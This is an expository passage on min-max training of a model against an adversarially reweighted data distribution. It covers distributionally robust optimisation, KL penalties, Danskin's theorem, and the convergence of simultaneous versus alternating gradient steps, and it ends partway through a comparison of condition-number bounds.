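# Alternating optimisation of a model and its training distribution in min-max objectives: stability and convergence

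## What does it mean to train a model against its own data distribution?

Machine-learning models usually learn from a fixed collection of examples, but in min-max training the data distribution changes along with the model. One set of parameters, the model, learns to do well on the data it receives. A second set determines that data, and the training algorithm adjusts these parameters to favour data on which the model does badly. Researchers use this approach to make classifiers reliable for small subgroups of people, harden image recognisers against tampered pictures, give simulated agents harder practice tasks, and train language models to withstand hostile prompts. The mathematics is older than these uses. Operations researchers call it distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's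 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

The *learner*, with parameters θ, is the model being trained. The *adversary*, with parameters φ, is whatever chooses the data. Both words are shorthand for lists of numbers that an algorithm adjusts, and a player "gains" when the number it is meant to minimise or maximise moves in the intended direction.

### Average loss and its blind spot

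In ordinary training, a loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the average loss contains one slope for each parameter and points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from the parameters. Training converges when the parameters approach a single point where the gradient is zero. If the learning rate is too large, the steps overshoot that point.

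Suppose 95% of the examples in a data set come from a majority group and 5% from a minority. Model A errs on 4% of the majority and 60% of the minority, or 6.8% overall. Model B errs on 10% and 12%, or 10.1% overall. Training on average loss favours A, but B is better when models are scored by their worse group, at 12% error against 60%. The ranking by average error depends on the minority's share of the data, *s*. A's average error is 4 + 56*s* per cent and B's is 10 + 2*s* per cent, so A has the lower average when *s* is below one ninth (about 11%) and B does when it is above.

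Real models show gaps of this size. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water. The network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives a simpler case, a linear classifier that gets 97% of a majority and 58% of a minority right. The same kind of classifier, trained on the worse group's loss instead, scores 83% and 82%.

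### The joint objective

The worst-group criterion is one instance of a general objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(\theta; x)\big]$$

Here ℓ(θ; x) is the learner's loss on example x, p_φ is the data distribution described by the adversary's parameters φ, and 𝔼 is the average over examples from that distribution. U is the *uncertainty set*, the set of distributions the adversary may choose from. For a given learner, the inner maximum is the *worst-case loss* Φ(θ). The outer minimisation finds the learner with the smallest worst-case loss. A gradient method moves θ down the slope of this objective and φ up it, so it is called gradient descent-ascent.

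In the worked case, φ is the minority's share, which the adversary may set anywhere from 0 to 1. Φ is 60% for A and 12% for B. The adversary puts all its weight on one group. Sagawa and colleagues explain that this always happens when U contains every mixture of fixed groups, because the expected loss is linear in the weights and a linear function over such a set reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group has all the weight.

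If the data that the model meets in use follow some distribution in U, its loss there cannot exceed Φ(θ). Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, describe two ways this bound can fail to be useful. If U is too small, it may leave out the true distribution, and then Φ guarantees nothing about the loss there, while if U is too large, the bound is so loose that we learn little about the true loss by minimising it.

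### Why the adversary needs a restraint

An unconstrained adversary picks data on which no model can do well, for example by attaching wrong labels to pictures or selecting examples that were already mislabelled. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same failure in reinforcement learning, where an adversary that builds mazes to minimise the agent's reward walls off the goal. Every learner then has an equally bad worst case, so Φ no longer separates good learners from bad ones, and the agent has nothing to learn from. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) therefore requires that some single model be able to reach low loss on both the whole uncertainty set and the test data. That often means the adversary may change which inputs appear,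 but not the relation between input and correct label.

The trouble can arise even with a set that looks modest, such as the classic one studied in *Just Train Twice* (2021), which contains every subpopulation that makes up a fraction α of the training data. The worst-case loss over this set is the average loss on the α-fraction of examples with the highest loss. Suppose the loss counts errors and α = 5%, the size of the minority in the worked case. Both models err on more than 5% of all examples, so for either one the adversary can choose a subpopulation made up entirely of mistakes, and Φ is 100% for both. At α = 10%, Φ is 68% for A and 100% for B, so worst-case training would pick A, the model that fails the minority.

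One restraint is a leash to the real data. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when q puts weight on something that p rules out. The adversary can face a hard limit on this distance, but Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found a hard limit impractical to enforce on a neural network, and charged a price instead:

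$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(\theta; x)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, p)$$

An adversary that can represent any distribution has a closed-form best response, which multiplies the real probability of each example by e^(ℓ/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. With τ = 0.2 and errors written as fractions, this raises the minority's share from 5% to 46% against A, but only to 5.5% against B, whose error rates are similar in both groups. With the penalty subtracted, the worst case is 15.4% for A and 10.1% for B, so B is better. With τ = 1 the figures are 7.7% and 10.1%, so A is better again. The choice of the penalty weight τ therefore reflects a judgement about how far the real data might drift. A very high τ recovers average-loss training, and a τ near zero gives training on the worst group's loss.

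The choice of reference weights for the penalty also matters. Two recent applications, *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) and *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), penalise group weights for departing from equal weights, whatever the groups' sizes. The CT paper uses the penalty to stop the weights from collapsing onto a single hard group. It equates a very large penalty with ordinary training, but that is right only if the groups are the same size. In the worked case, equal weights give A an error of 32% and B an error of 11%, so B is better even before the adversary changes the weights.

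Limiting how far the training distribution can move from the real data does not help when the real data contains a group on which no model can do well. Suppose a third group consists of photographs from a broken camera, on which model B errs 50% of the time and the best possible model 49% of the time. A model that errs on 45% of each ordinary group and 49% of the broken-camera pictures now beats B on worst-group loss, which is absurd because B is far better on both ordinary groups. Słowik and Bottou propose subtracting a constant from each group's loss, such as the best loss that a model trained on that group alone reaches. With constants of 3%, 10% and 49%, B's largest excess is 7 points and the other model's is 42. Other methods use the same idea. Dennis and colleagues reward their maze builder for *regret*, the gap between the reward of a second agent and that of the learner in the same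 maze, so an unsolvable maze earns nothing. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi, a 2023 method for choosing how much text a language model should see from each source, uses loss in excess of a reference model's.

### What the adversary can be

So far φ has mostly been a short list of group weights, and this version is widely used. The groups can be demographic groups, text sources in a pretraining corpus, or, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), problems binned by difficulty.

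Other adversaries have far more freedom. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the adversary can add a small change δ to every input. The paper maximises over each δ separately, inside the average. This is equivalent to maximising the average over φ, where φ is the list of all the changes, because each δ affects only its own example. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the adversary is a language model that writes prompts for another language model. The two models have separate reward functions, so one player's gain need not equal the other's loss, and a single shared objective describes the game only loosely.

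| What φ describes | What the adversary controls | What restrains it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on groups | The share of each predefined group | Only existing groups, often with a KL penalty | Sagawa and colleagues |
| A weighting network | A weight for every training example | KL penalty towards equal weights | Michel and colleagues (2022) |
| A generative model | A probability for every possible example | KL penalty towards the real data | Michel and colleagues (2021) |
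| A perturbation of each input | A small change to every example | Maximum size of the change | Mądry and colleagues |
| A generator of environments | The layout of a simulated task | Regret in place of raw loss | Dennis and colleagues |
| A language model that writes prompts | The text that the learner must answer | KL penalty towards a reference model | *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* |

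### Two notions of a solution

Training on a fixed data set has an obvious goal, the lowest loss. With two players there are two candidates.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair (θ*, φ*) at which neither player gains by moving alone. If A and B are the only learners available, B facing an all-minority mixture is such a pair, because switching to A would raise the error from 12% to 60% and moving any weight back to the majority would lower it. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, measure the distance from equilibrium with the Nash gap, which is the learner's loss against the strongest adversary minus the lowest loss any learner reaches on the current adversary's data. The gap is 60 − 6.8 = 53.2 points for A on the real 95/5 mixture and zero for B on the all-minority mixture. Equilibrium is attractive because it can provide guarantees, such as the proof in *Chasing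 Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) that a defending language model at equilibrium with an attacking one answers any attacker prompt safely.

The other candidate is the *minimum of the worst-case loss* Φ. It is a condition on the learner alone and assumes that the adversary always plays its best response.

If (θ*, φ*) is a Nash equilibrium, then θ* minimises Φ. This is because Φ(θ*) is the loss of θ* on φ*'s data, no other learner has a lower loss on those data, and every learner's worst-case loss is at least its loss on them. The converse holds in *convex-concave* problems, where the loss is convex in θ (bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph) and concave in φ (shaped like an upturned bowl). Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) explain in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave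 Minimax Optimization?* that a classical theorem then makes it irrelevant which player chooses first, provided the players' choices come from suitably bounded sets. The two notions of solution therefore coincide.

Neural networks break the condition, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two groups and a single parameter *w*. Ignoring a small quadratic term, one group's loss is tanh(1 + *w*) and the other's is tanh(1 − *w*). The worse of the two is lowest at *w* = 0, where both equal 0.76. The mixture that balances the groups there is half and half. But on that fixed mixture, the learner can lower its average loss to 0.48 by moving to *w* = 1, where the two losses are 0.96 and 0. So *w* = 0 minimises Φ but belongs to no Nash equilibrium. Słowik and Bottou doubt that this happens often in large networks, since the loss surface along their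 training paths tends to be nearly flat in most directions.

Jin and colleagues give the example −θ² + 5θφ − φ². The adversary's best reply to θ is φ = 2.5θ, which gives Φ(θ) = 5.25θ², with its minimum at zero. If φ stays at zero, however, the learner's loss is −θ², which falls as θ moves away from zero in either direction. Zero is the safe choice only because the coupling term 5θφ lets the adversary raise the loss when θ moves. Some objectives, such as sin(θ + φ), have no equilibrium, because each player can undo the other's move, while Φ is 1 for every θ.

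*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids the difficulty for group weights. If one optimises over all bounded functions instead of a network's parameters, the minimax theorem applies, and fitting the single hardest mixture of groups solves the worst-group problem. The model and the mixture then don't need to be trained against each other. However, this requires a model that can fit any mixture optimally, which real networks with finite data only approximate.

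For ordinary parameter training, the minimum of Φ is the safer target. Jin and colleagues show that it always exists when the objective is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets, whereas an equilibrium may not. It also suits how the model is used, since the user keeps θ and discards φ after training. Finding the minimum or an equilibrium exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works on every instance. Algorithms are therefore designed to find local versions, such as a θ at which the slope of Φ is close to zero.

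## Why are the model and the distribution updated in turn?

The worst-case loss Φ(θ) is a maximum over data distributions, and a training algorithm needs its gradient to reduce it. The ideal procedure holds θ fixed, finds the worst distribution φ* for it, takes one gradient step for the learner on data from φ*, and repeats. Solving the whole inner problem before every learner step usually takes too much computation, so practical methods alternate between partly improving the adversary, which chooses the distribution, and updating the learner. These methods differ mainly in how far they move each player before switching to the other.

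### The slope of a worst case

Write L(θ, φ) for the objective, meaning the learner's average loss on data from φ minus any penalty on the adversary. The gradient of Φ ought to have two parts, since a change in θ alters the loss on the current worst distribution and also alters which distribution is worst. Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin proved in the 1960s in work on allocating weapons, removes the second part. Suppose U is closed and bounded, L and its gradient in θ are continuous, and φ* is the only worst distribution for θ. Then

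$$\nabla \Phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \phi^*)$$

The learner can treat the worst-case data as fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on them. This works because L is flat in φ at a maximum inside U, so a small shift in φ* changes L only by a second-order amount. If the maximum is at a corner of U, a small change in θ normally doesn't move φ*.

Jin and colleagues' objective −θ² + 5θφ − φ² illustrates the theorem. The best reply is φ = 2.5θ, which gives Φ(θ) = 5.25θ². The learner's gradient with φ held fixed is −2θ + 5φ. At the best reply this equals 10.5θ, the slope of Φ.

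When several worst cases tie, a gradient step computed from only one of them can raise the worst-case loss Φ. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives an example in which the adversary picks δ between −1 and 1 to maximise θδ, so that Φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the algorithm picks δ = 1, the gradient in θ is 1, so a descent step moves θ below 0 and raises |θ|. Mądry and colleagues had stated that any single maximiser yields a direction that lowers Φ, provided its gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted this with a counterexample. A step is sure to lower Φ only if it lowers the loss on every tied worst case.

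Latorre and colleagues built a method that searches for such a direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it made the classifier robust faster early in training than the standard method did, and it was more stable. The standard method still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which are both very common. Cevher remarks that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice. A plausible reason is that near a tie the learner only steps back and forth across it, by a distance that shrinks with the learning rate.

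### An adversary that falls short of the worst case

Danskin's theorem assumes that the inner maximisation is solved exactly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved only approximately, but that training still works well, at least against the kind of attack used in training. The error in the learner's gradient depends on the *coupling*, which is how fast one player's gradient changes as the other player moves. If the coupling is at most C and the adversary is at distance d from its best reply, the learner's gradient is wrong by at most C × d.

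In −θ² + 5θφ − φ², the coupling coefficient is 5. The adversary starts at φ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, so each of its steps covers half the remaining distance to 2.5θ.

| Adversary steps before the learner moves | φ | Learner's gradient | Share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2θ | Wrong direction |
| 1 | 1.25θ | 4.25θ | 40% |
| 3 | 2.19θ | 8.94θ | 85% |
| 5 | 2.42θ | 10.11θ | 96% |
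| Exact best reply | 2.5θ | 10.5θ | 100% |

One adversary step is enough to turn the learner round, and the later steps add less and less.

The adversary also keeps its progress from one turn to the next. If the learner starts at θ = 1 and takes a step with learning rate 0.05 after a single adversary step, it lands at 0.79, where the best reply is 1.97. The adversary continues from 1.25, and one more step takes it to 1.61, which gives the learner 78% of the true slope. This carry-over is the main argument for short turns. Sebbouh, Cuturi and Peyré (2021), in *Randomized Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, use a general version of this argument for objectives that are strongly concave in φ, meaning they curve downwards by at least a fixed amount μ everywhere. If gradients change by at most L per unit of distance, the best reply moves at most κ = L/μ times as far as the learner does, so the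 old adversary stays nearly up to date when the learner takes small steps.

The argument fails when gradient ascent gets stuck. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-parameter example, which amounts to a one-layer network with a single data point:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1 \le x \le 1}\ \max(\theta x, 0)^2$$

At θ = 1 the worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and the learner's gradient is 2. However, the loss is flat at x = 0, so an ascent method can stop there. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the learner's gradient is then zero and training stalls. The same happens from any negative starting point, because the loss is zero and flat there too. Reaching only x = 0.9 is much less harmful, because the learner's gradient is 1.62 and has the correct sign.

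Perturbations of images pose the same risk, since the loss is not concave in the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their attack finds only local maxima, but argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the learner's step still makes progress against an adversary confined to that set. This guarantee is weaker and does not cover stronger attacks outside the set.

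### When the worst distribution has a formula

Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the adversary needs no gradient steps, since it can use the closed-form best response described earlier. For *n* training examples with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, it chooses weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one and maximise

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i w_i \log(n w_i)$$

*Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) derives the answer by setting the derivative to zero under the constraint on the sum. This makes log wᵢ equal to ℓᵢ/τ plus a constant, and hence

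$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

The denominator is the *normaliser*. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits the result to Hu and Hong (2013) and notes that this adversary changes the probabilities of the observed examples but never adds new ones.

Three examples with losses 0, 1 and 2 have exponentials exp(loss/τ) of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 when τ = 1. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.09, 0.245 and 0.665. When τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the weights are about 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. Halving τ therefore shifts more of the training weight onto the hardest example.

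The penalty also removes ties, because the penalised problem has exactly one best set of weights. Danskin's theorem then applies without reservation. Substituting the weights back eliminates the adversary altogether and leaves an ordinary minimisation over θ:

$$\Phi(\theta) = \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i(\theta)/\tau}\Big)$$

For the three losses, this gives 1.31 at τ = 1 and 1.52 at τ = 0.5, both between the average of 1 and the maximum of 2. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models on an objective of this form. One variant learns the strength of the reweighting along with the model.

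The formula is rarely practical to apply exactly, because its normaliser depends on the current loss of every training example. With a million examples and minibatches of 100, that means computing losses on 10,000 minibatches before each learner step. Applying the formula within each minibatch avoids this computation but distorts the weights. In the three-example case at τ = 0.5, minibatches of two give average weights of 0.046, 0.333 and 0.621, so the middle example counts almost three times as much as it should. Minibatches of one give every example the same weight, which is ordinary average-loss training.

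Michel and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, keep a running normaliser, averaged over several recent minibatches. Too short a window risks underestimating it when a few rare examples carry large weights, and too long a window mixes in losses from an older version of the model. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) changes the objective instead:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big\{\alpha + \frac{\tau}{\rho}\log\big(1 + \rho\, e^{(\ell_i(\theta)-\alpha)/\tau}\big)\Big\}$$

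Here α is a number trained together with θ that replaces the normaliser. Because the expression is an average over examples, a random minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The expression changes the problem slightly, since no example's weight can exceed 1/ρ. In one of the paper's experiments, ρ = 0.001 gave the best compromise between accuracy and ease of optimisation.

Neither remedy gives the parameters of a neural-network adversary. When the adversary is a generative model, the formula describes only the distribution the network should represent, and the network still has to approach it by gradient steps. For an adversary that perturbs pixels or writes prompts, there is usually no such formula.

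### Four schedules and their costs

Without a formula, the designer must decide how to divide gradient steps between the learner and the adversary. Below, *a* is the learner's learning rate and *b* is the adversary's. Every gradient uses the latest parameters unless otherwise noted in the comment.

```
SIMULTANEOUS
repeat:
    g = ∇θ L(θ, φ)
    h = ∇φ L(θ, φ)            # same old θ and φ as for g
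    θ = θ − a·g
    φ = φ + b·h

ALTERNATING
repeat:
    φ = φ + b·∇φ L(θ, φ)
    θ = θ − a·∇θ L(θ, φ)      # already uses the new φ

PHASED
repeat:
    M times: φ = φ + b·∇φ L(θ, φ)      # θ frozen
    N times: θ = θ − a·∇θ L(θ, φ)      # φ frozen

NESTED
repeat:
    K times: φ = φ + b·∇φ L(θ, φ)      # θ frozen
    θ = θ − a·∇θ L(θ, φ)               # one step only
```

We can measure computation in gradient evaluations, where one evaluation is a forward and backward pass on a minibatch to get one player's gradient. A nested loop with K adversary steps needs K + 1 evaluations per learner step, while simultaneous and alternating steps need 2. With K = 10, a run of 100,000 learner steps takes 1.1 million evaluations under the nested schedule and 200,000 under either single-step schedule.

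| Schedule | Gradient evaluations per learner step | Adversary that the learner trains against |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2 | The one from before its latest step |
| Alternating | 2 | One step fresher |
| Phased | 1 + M/N | Well trained at first, then increasingly out of date |
| Nested | K + 1 | Close to the worst case, if K is large enough |

Alternation gives the learner a more up-to-date adversary than simultaneous steps do for the same number of evaluations. Simultaneous steps still have a practical advantage when both players share one objective and one minibatch, because a single backward pass can compute both gradients. Phased training with equal phases uses 2 evaluations per learner step, the same as single-step alternation, so the number of evaluations alone is not a reason to choose one over the other.

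Sebbouh and colleagues report that practitioners rarely run the nested loop to a guaranteed accuracy, since that requires a test of when the adversary is good enough. They usually fix K in advance, and theory had offered little guidance on the choice. The paper's own method, randomised stochastic gradient descent ascent (RSGDA), replaces the loop with a coin toss:

```
RSGDA
repeat:
    with probability p:  θ = θ − a·∇θ L(θ, φ)
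    otherwise:           φ = φ + b·∇φ L(θ, φ)
```

On average, the adversary takes 1/p − 1 steps per learner step, so p = 1/(K + 1) gives the same ratio as a nested loop of length K and uses the same amount of computation. The two performed similarly in the paper's test. The random version is easier to analyse because every iteration follows the same rule, so one inequality can cover the whole run.

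The analysis also shows that comparing methods by computation per learner step can be misleading, because the learner can safely use a larger learning rate, roughly in proportion to 1/p, when the adversary takes more steps between learner steps. For strongly concave inner problems, any p between 1/κ and 1/2 reaches a given accuracy in the same order of total steps. In practice, the best p varied more by task. It was 0.25 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 0.95 for matching two sets of cell measurements.

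### Two meanings of "alternating"

Researchers use "alternating" both for single steps taken in turn and for long phases in which one player trains to completion. The difference can decide whether training works. In Słowik and Bottou's two-group example, the losses are tanh(1 + *w*) and tanh(1 − *w*), and the lowest worst-case loss is 0.76, at *w* = 0. Suppose the adversary always puts all its weight on the group with the higher loss. If the learner takes one step of learning rate 0.1 after each adversary move, *w* moves towards zero and then stays within 0.042 of it, which keeps the worst-case loss below 0.78. If the learner instead trains until the chosen group's loss is zero, *w* jumps to −1, the adversary switches groups, *w* jumps to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely, with a worst-case loss of 0.96 after every phase.

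Published results on alternating updates can seem to conflict because they study turns of different lengths. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies "alternating best response", in which each player fully optimises against the other's last choice. It proves that this process may never converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) proves that taking turns of one gradient step each converges faster than updating simultaneously on objectives that curve strongly upwards in θ and downwards in φ. The first result therefore does not apply to single-step turns, nor the second to long phases.

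The term "gradient descent-ascent" can refer to either simultaneous or alternating steps, and Lee and colleagues use it for both. *Convergence Analysis of Randomized SGDA under NC-PL Condition for Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2023) describes the stochastic version in its text with both gradients taken at the old parameters, which is a simultaneous step, but its pseudocode updates the learner using the updated adversary, which is an alternating step. Which player moves first matters less than whether the steps alternate. Lee and colleagues update the learner first and Sebbouh and colleagues the adversary, but in a long run of single steps the two orders produce the same kind of sequence and differ only in how it starts and stops.

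## Do alternating steps converge in the simplest games?

The smallest game in which alternating and simultaneous steps behave differently has one parameter per player. It comes from group reweighting, and we can work out how each schedule behaves with school algebra.

### A test game with two groups

Suppose a learner with a single parameter θ has a loss of θ on one group of examples and −θ on another. Both numbers are distances from some common level, so a negative value only means a loss below that level. Raising θ hurts the first group exactly as much as it helps the second. The adversary puts weight *q* on the first group and 1 − *q* on the second, which gives the objective

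$$L(\theta, \phi) = q\theta + (1-q)(-\theta) = \theta\phi, \qquad \phi = 2q - 1$$

Here φ is 1 when all the weight is on the first group, −1 when it is all on the second, and 0 when the groups count equally. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the only Nash equilibrium is θ = 0, φ = 0. The learner's gradient is φ and the adversary's is θ, so each depends only on the other player's parameter. In the calculation, we let φ take any value.

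Let η be the learning rate of both players, and mark the new parameters with a dash. A simultaneous step is θ′ = θ − ηφ and φ′ = φ + ηθ. Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$\theta'^2 + \phi'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(\theta^2 + \phi^2)$$

Every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², whatever the current values of θ and φ. With η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 0.5, φ = 0, the distance grows from 0.5 to about 72 in 1,000 steps. The path spirals outward, taking about 63 steps per turn. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. The distance grows by 37% per turn at η = 0.1 and by 3% at η = 0.01.

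Now let the learner move first and the adversary reply to the new θ, so that θ′ = θ − ηφ and φ′ = φ + ηθ′. Consider the quantity E = θ² + φ² − ηθφ. Its value after the step is

$$E' = \theta'^2 + \phi'(\phi' - \eta\theta') = \theta'^2 + \phi'\phi = \phi^2 + \theta'(\theta' + \eta\phi) = \phi^2 + \theta'\theta = E$$

This derivation uses only the two update rules. E never changes, and for η below 2 the points with the same value of E form an ellipse around the solution, so the players move around this ellipse forever. From the same start with η = 0.1, their distance from the solution stays between 0.488 and 0.513, and the weight on the first group swings between 25% and 75%. If the adversary moves first, the last term of E changes sign, but the players still cycle around the solution.

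The difference comes from how each kind of step changes areas. An alternating step consists of two slides, one along each axis, and in each slide the distance moved depends only on the other coordinate. These slides preserve area, so an alternating step can neither inflate a region of starting points nor shrink it to a single point. A simultaneous step multiplies every area by 1 + η². *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that in games of this form with any number of parameters, simultaneous steps also diverge at every fixed learning rate, and alternating steps also stay bounded if the learning rate is small enough. Plain alternation therefore prevents divergence on this game, but it does not converge.

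### Coupling against damping

A penalty on the adversary changes the picture. Let the two groups' losses be cθ and −cθ, where the coupling *c* sets how quickly the groups pull apart when the learner moves, and charge the adversary for uneven weights:

$$L(\theta, \phi) = c\,\theta\phi - \frac{\mu}{2}\phi^2$$

A KL penalty of strength τ towards equal weights has almost exactly this form when the weights are nearly equal, with μ = τ. The solution is still θ = 0, φ = 0, and the penalty now pulls φ back towards 0 at every step.

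One full update multiplies the pair (θ, φ) by a fixed 2 × 2 matrix, so repeated updates converge if both eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. This happens exactly when the determinant is below 1 and the absolute value of the trace is below 1 plus the determinant. The conditions below assume that c is not zero and ημ is less than 2.

| Schedule | Determinant | Trace | Converges when |
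|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 − ημ + η²c² | 2 − ημ | ηc² < μ |
| Alternating | 1 − ημ | 2 − ημ − η²c² | η²c² < 4 − 2ημ |

With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.05, simultaneous steps converge only if the coupling is below about 0.71. Alternating steps converge up to a coupling of about 20. The eigenvalues also give the long-run speed:

| Coupling c | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|
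| 0.5 | Distance halves every 554 steps | Halves every 277 steps |
| 0.7 | Halves every 13,900 steps | Halves every 277 steps |
| 1 | Doubles every 278 steps | Halves every 277 steps |
| 5 | Doubles every 6 steps | Halves every 277 steps |
| 21 | More than doubles every step | Nearly doubles every step |

The values in the alternating column hardly change with the coupling until it reaches the limit, because the penalty alone sets how fast the ellipse shrinks. Past the limit, alternating steps abruptly stop converging.

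The simultaneous limit can be read as a comparison of two terms in the adversary's gradient. A learner step moves θ by ηcφ, which changes that gradient by ηc²φ, while the penalty contributes μφ. The interaction is *strong* when ηc² exceeds μ, meaning that a single learner step changes the gradient by more than the penalty does. The learner's change pushes φ towards zero, as the penalty does. Under alternation the adversary's next step includes this change, but under simultaneous steps it arrives one step late.

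Simultaneous steps can also converge with a smaller learning rate, but they do so much more slowly than alternating steps. For c = 1 and μ = 0.05, the best learning rate for simultaneous steps is 0.025, which halves the distance to the equilibrium every 2,200 steps. Alternating steps with a learning rate of 0.5 halve it every 55 steps.

If the players have separate learning rates, *a* for the learner and *b* for the adversary, the simultaneous condition becomes ac² < μ, which does not depend on *b*. Lowering *a* to 0.001 raises the limit on c from 0.71 to 7.1. The alternating condition becomes abc² < 4 − 2bμ, which depends on both rates.

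Strong interaction can also cause divergence when the adversary is perfect. The best reply to θ is φ = cθ/μ, so the learner's step against it is θ′ = (1 − ηc²/μ)θ. This converges only if ηc² is below 2μ, which with the same numbers means a coupling below 1. At c = 5, each step would put the learner on the opposite side of the solution, 49 times as far away. A nested loop thus needs a much smaller learner learning rate than single-step alternation does on this game. Sebbouh and colleagues found that more adversary steps permit a larger learner learning rate, which seems to contradict this result, but their guarantee also covers objectives that curve downwards in θ. On those objectives, the learner can diverge if the adversary lags too far behind, which is not a risk in the test game.

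### Coupling as a condition number

Let the learner have a penalty as well, so that L = (μ/2)θ² + cθφ − (μ/2)φ². A simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance from the solution by

$$(1 - \eta\mu)^2 + \eta^2c^2$$

For simultaneous steps, a learning rate of μ/(μ² + c²) minimises this factor, at 1 − 1/(1 + (c/μ)²). Cutting the squared distance by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) then takes roughly 1 + (c/μ)² steps, or about 10,000 if the coupling is 100 times the curvature. Alternating steps converge on this game whenever η is below 2/(c + μ). At η = 1/c, each alternating step multiplies the distance by about 1 − μ/c, so the same reduction takes about 50 steps with the same coupling and curvature. The number of steps therefore grows roughly with the square of c/μ when the steps are simultaneous, but only in proportion to c/μ when they alternate.

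The general theory keeps this pattern. It applies to objectives that curve upwards in θ by at least μ_θ everywhere and downwards in φ by at least μ_φ. Let L_θ and L_φ be the largest curvatures of the two players' own problems and L_θφ the largest coupling. A *condition number* compares the largest of such quantities with the smallest, and a large one means slow training. Lee and colleagues use three:

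$$\kappa_\theta = \frac{L_\theta}{\mu_\theta}, \qquad \kappa_\phi = \frac{L_\phi}{\mu_\phi}, \qquad \kappa_{\theta\phi} = \frac{L_{\theta\phi}}{\sqrt{\mu_\theta\,\mu_\phi}}$$

The first two measure how hard each player's problem would be with the other player held fixed. The third measures the interaction between the players and equals c/μ in the example above.

To bring the squared distance from the solution below ε, simultaneous steps need a number of iterations proportional to

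$$(\kappa_\theta + \kappa_\phi + \kappa_{\theta\phi}^2)\,\log(1/\epsilon)$$

Alternating steps need at most a number proportional to

$$\big(\kappa_\theta + \kappa_\phi + \kappa_{\theta\phi}(\sqrt{\kappa_\theta} + \sqrt{\kappa_\phi})\big)\,\log(1/\epsilon)$$

Both guarantees hold from any starting point. The simultaneous rate cannot improve, because Lee and colleagues construct a game with three parameters per player on which it takes that long at every pair of fixed learning rates. This is what makes the comparison a proof that alternation is faster, as two upper bounds alone could not show it. The size of the advantage depends on the coupling. With κ_θ = κ_φ = 100 and constants ignored, the expressions in front of the logarithm are:

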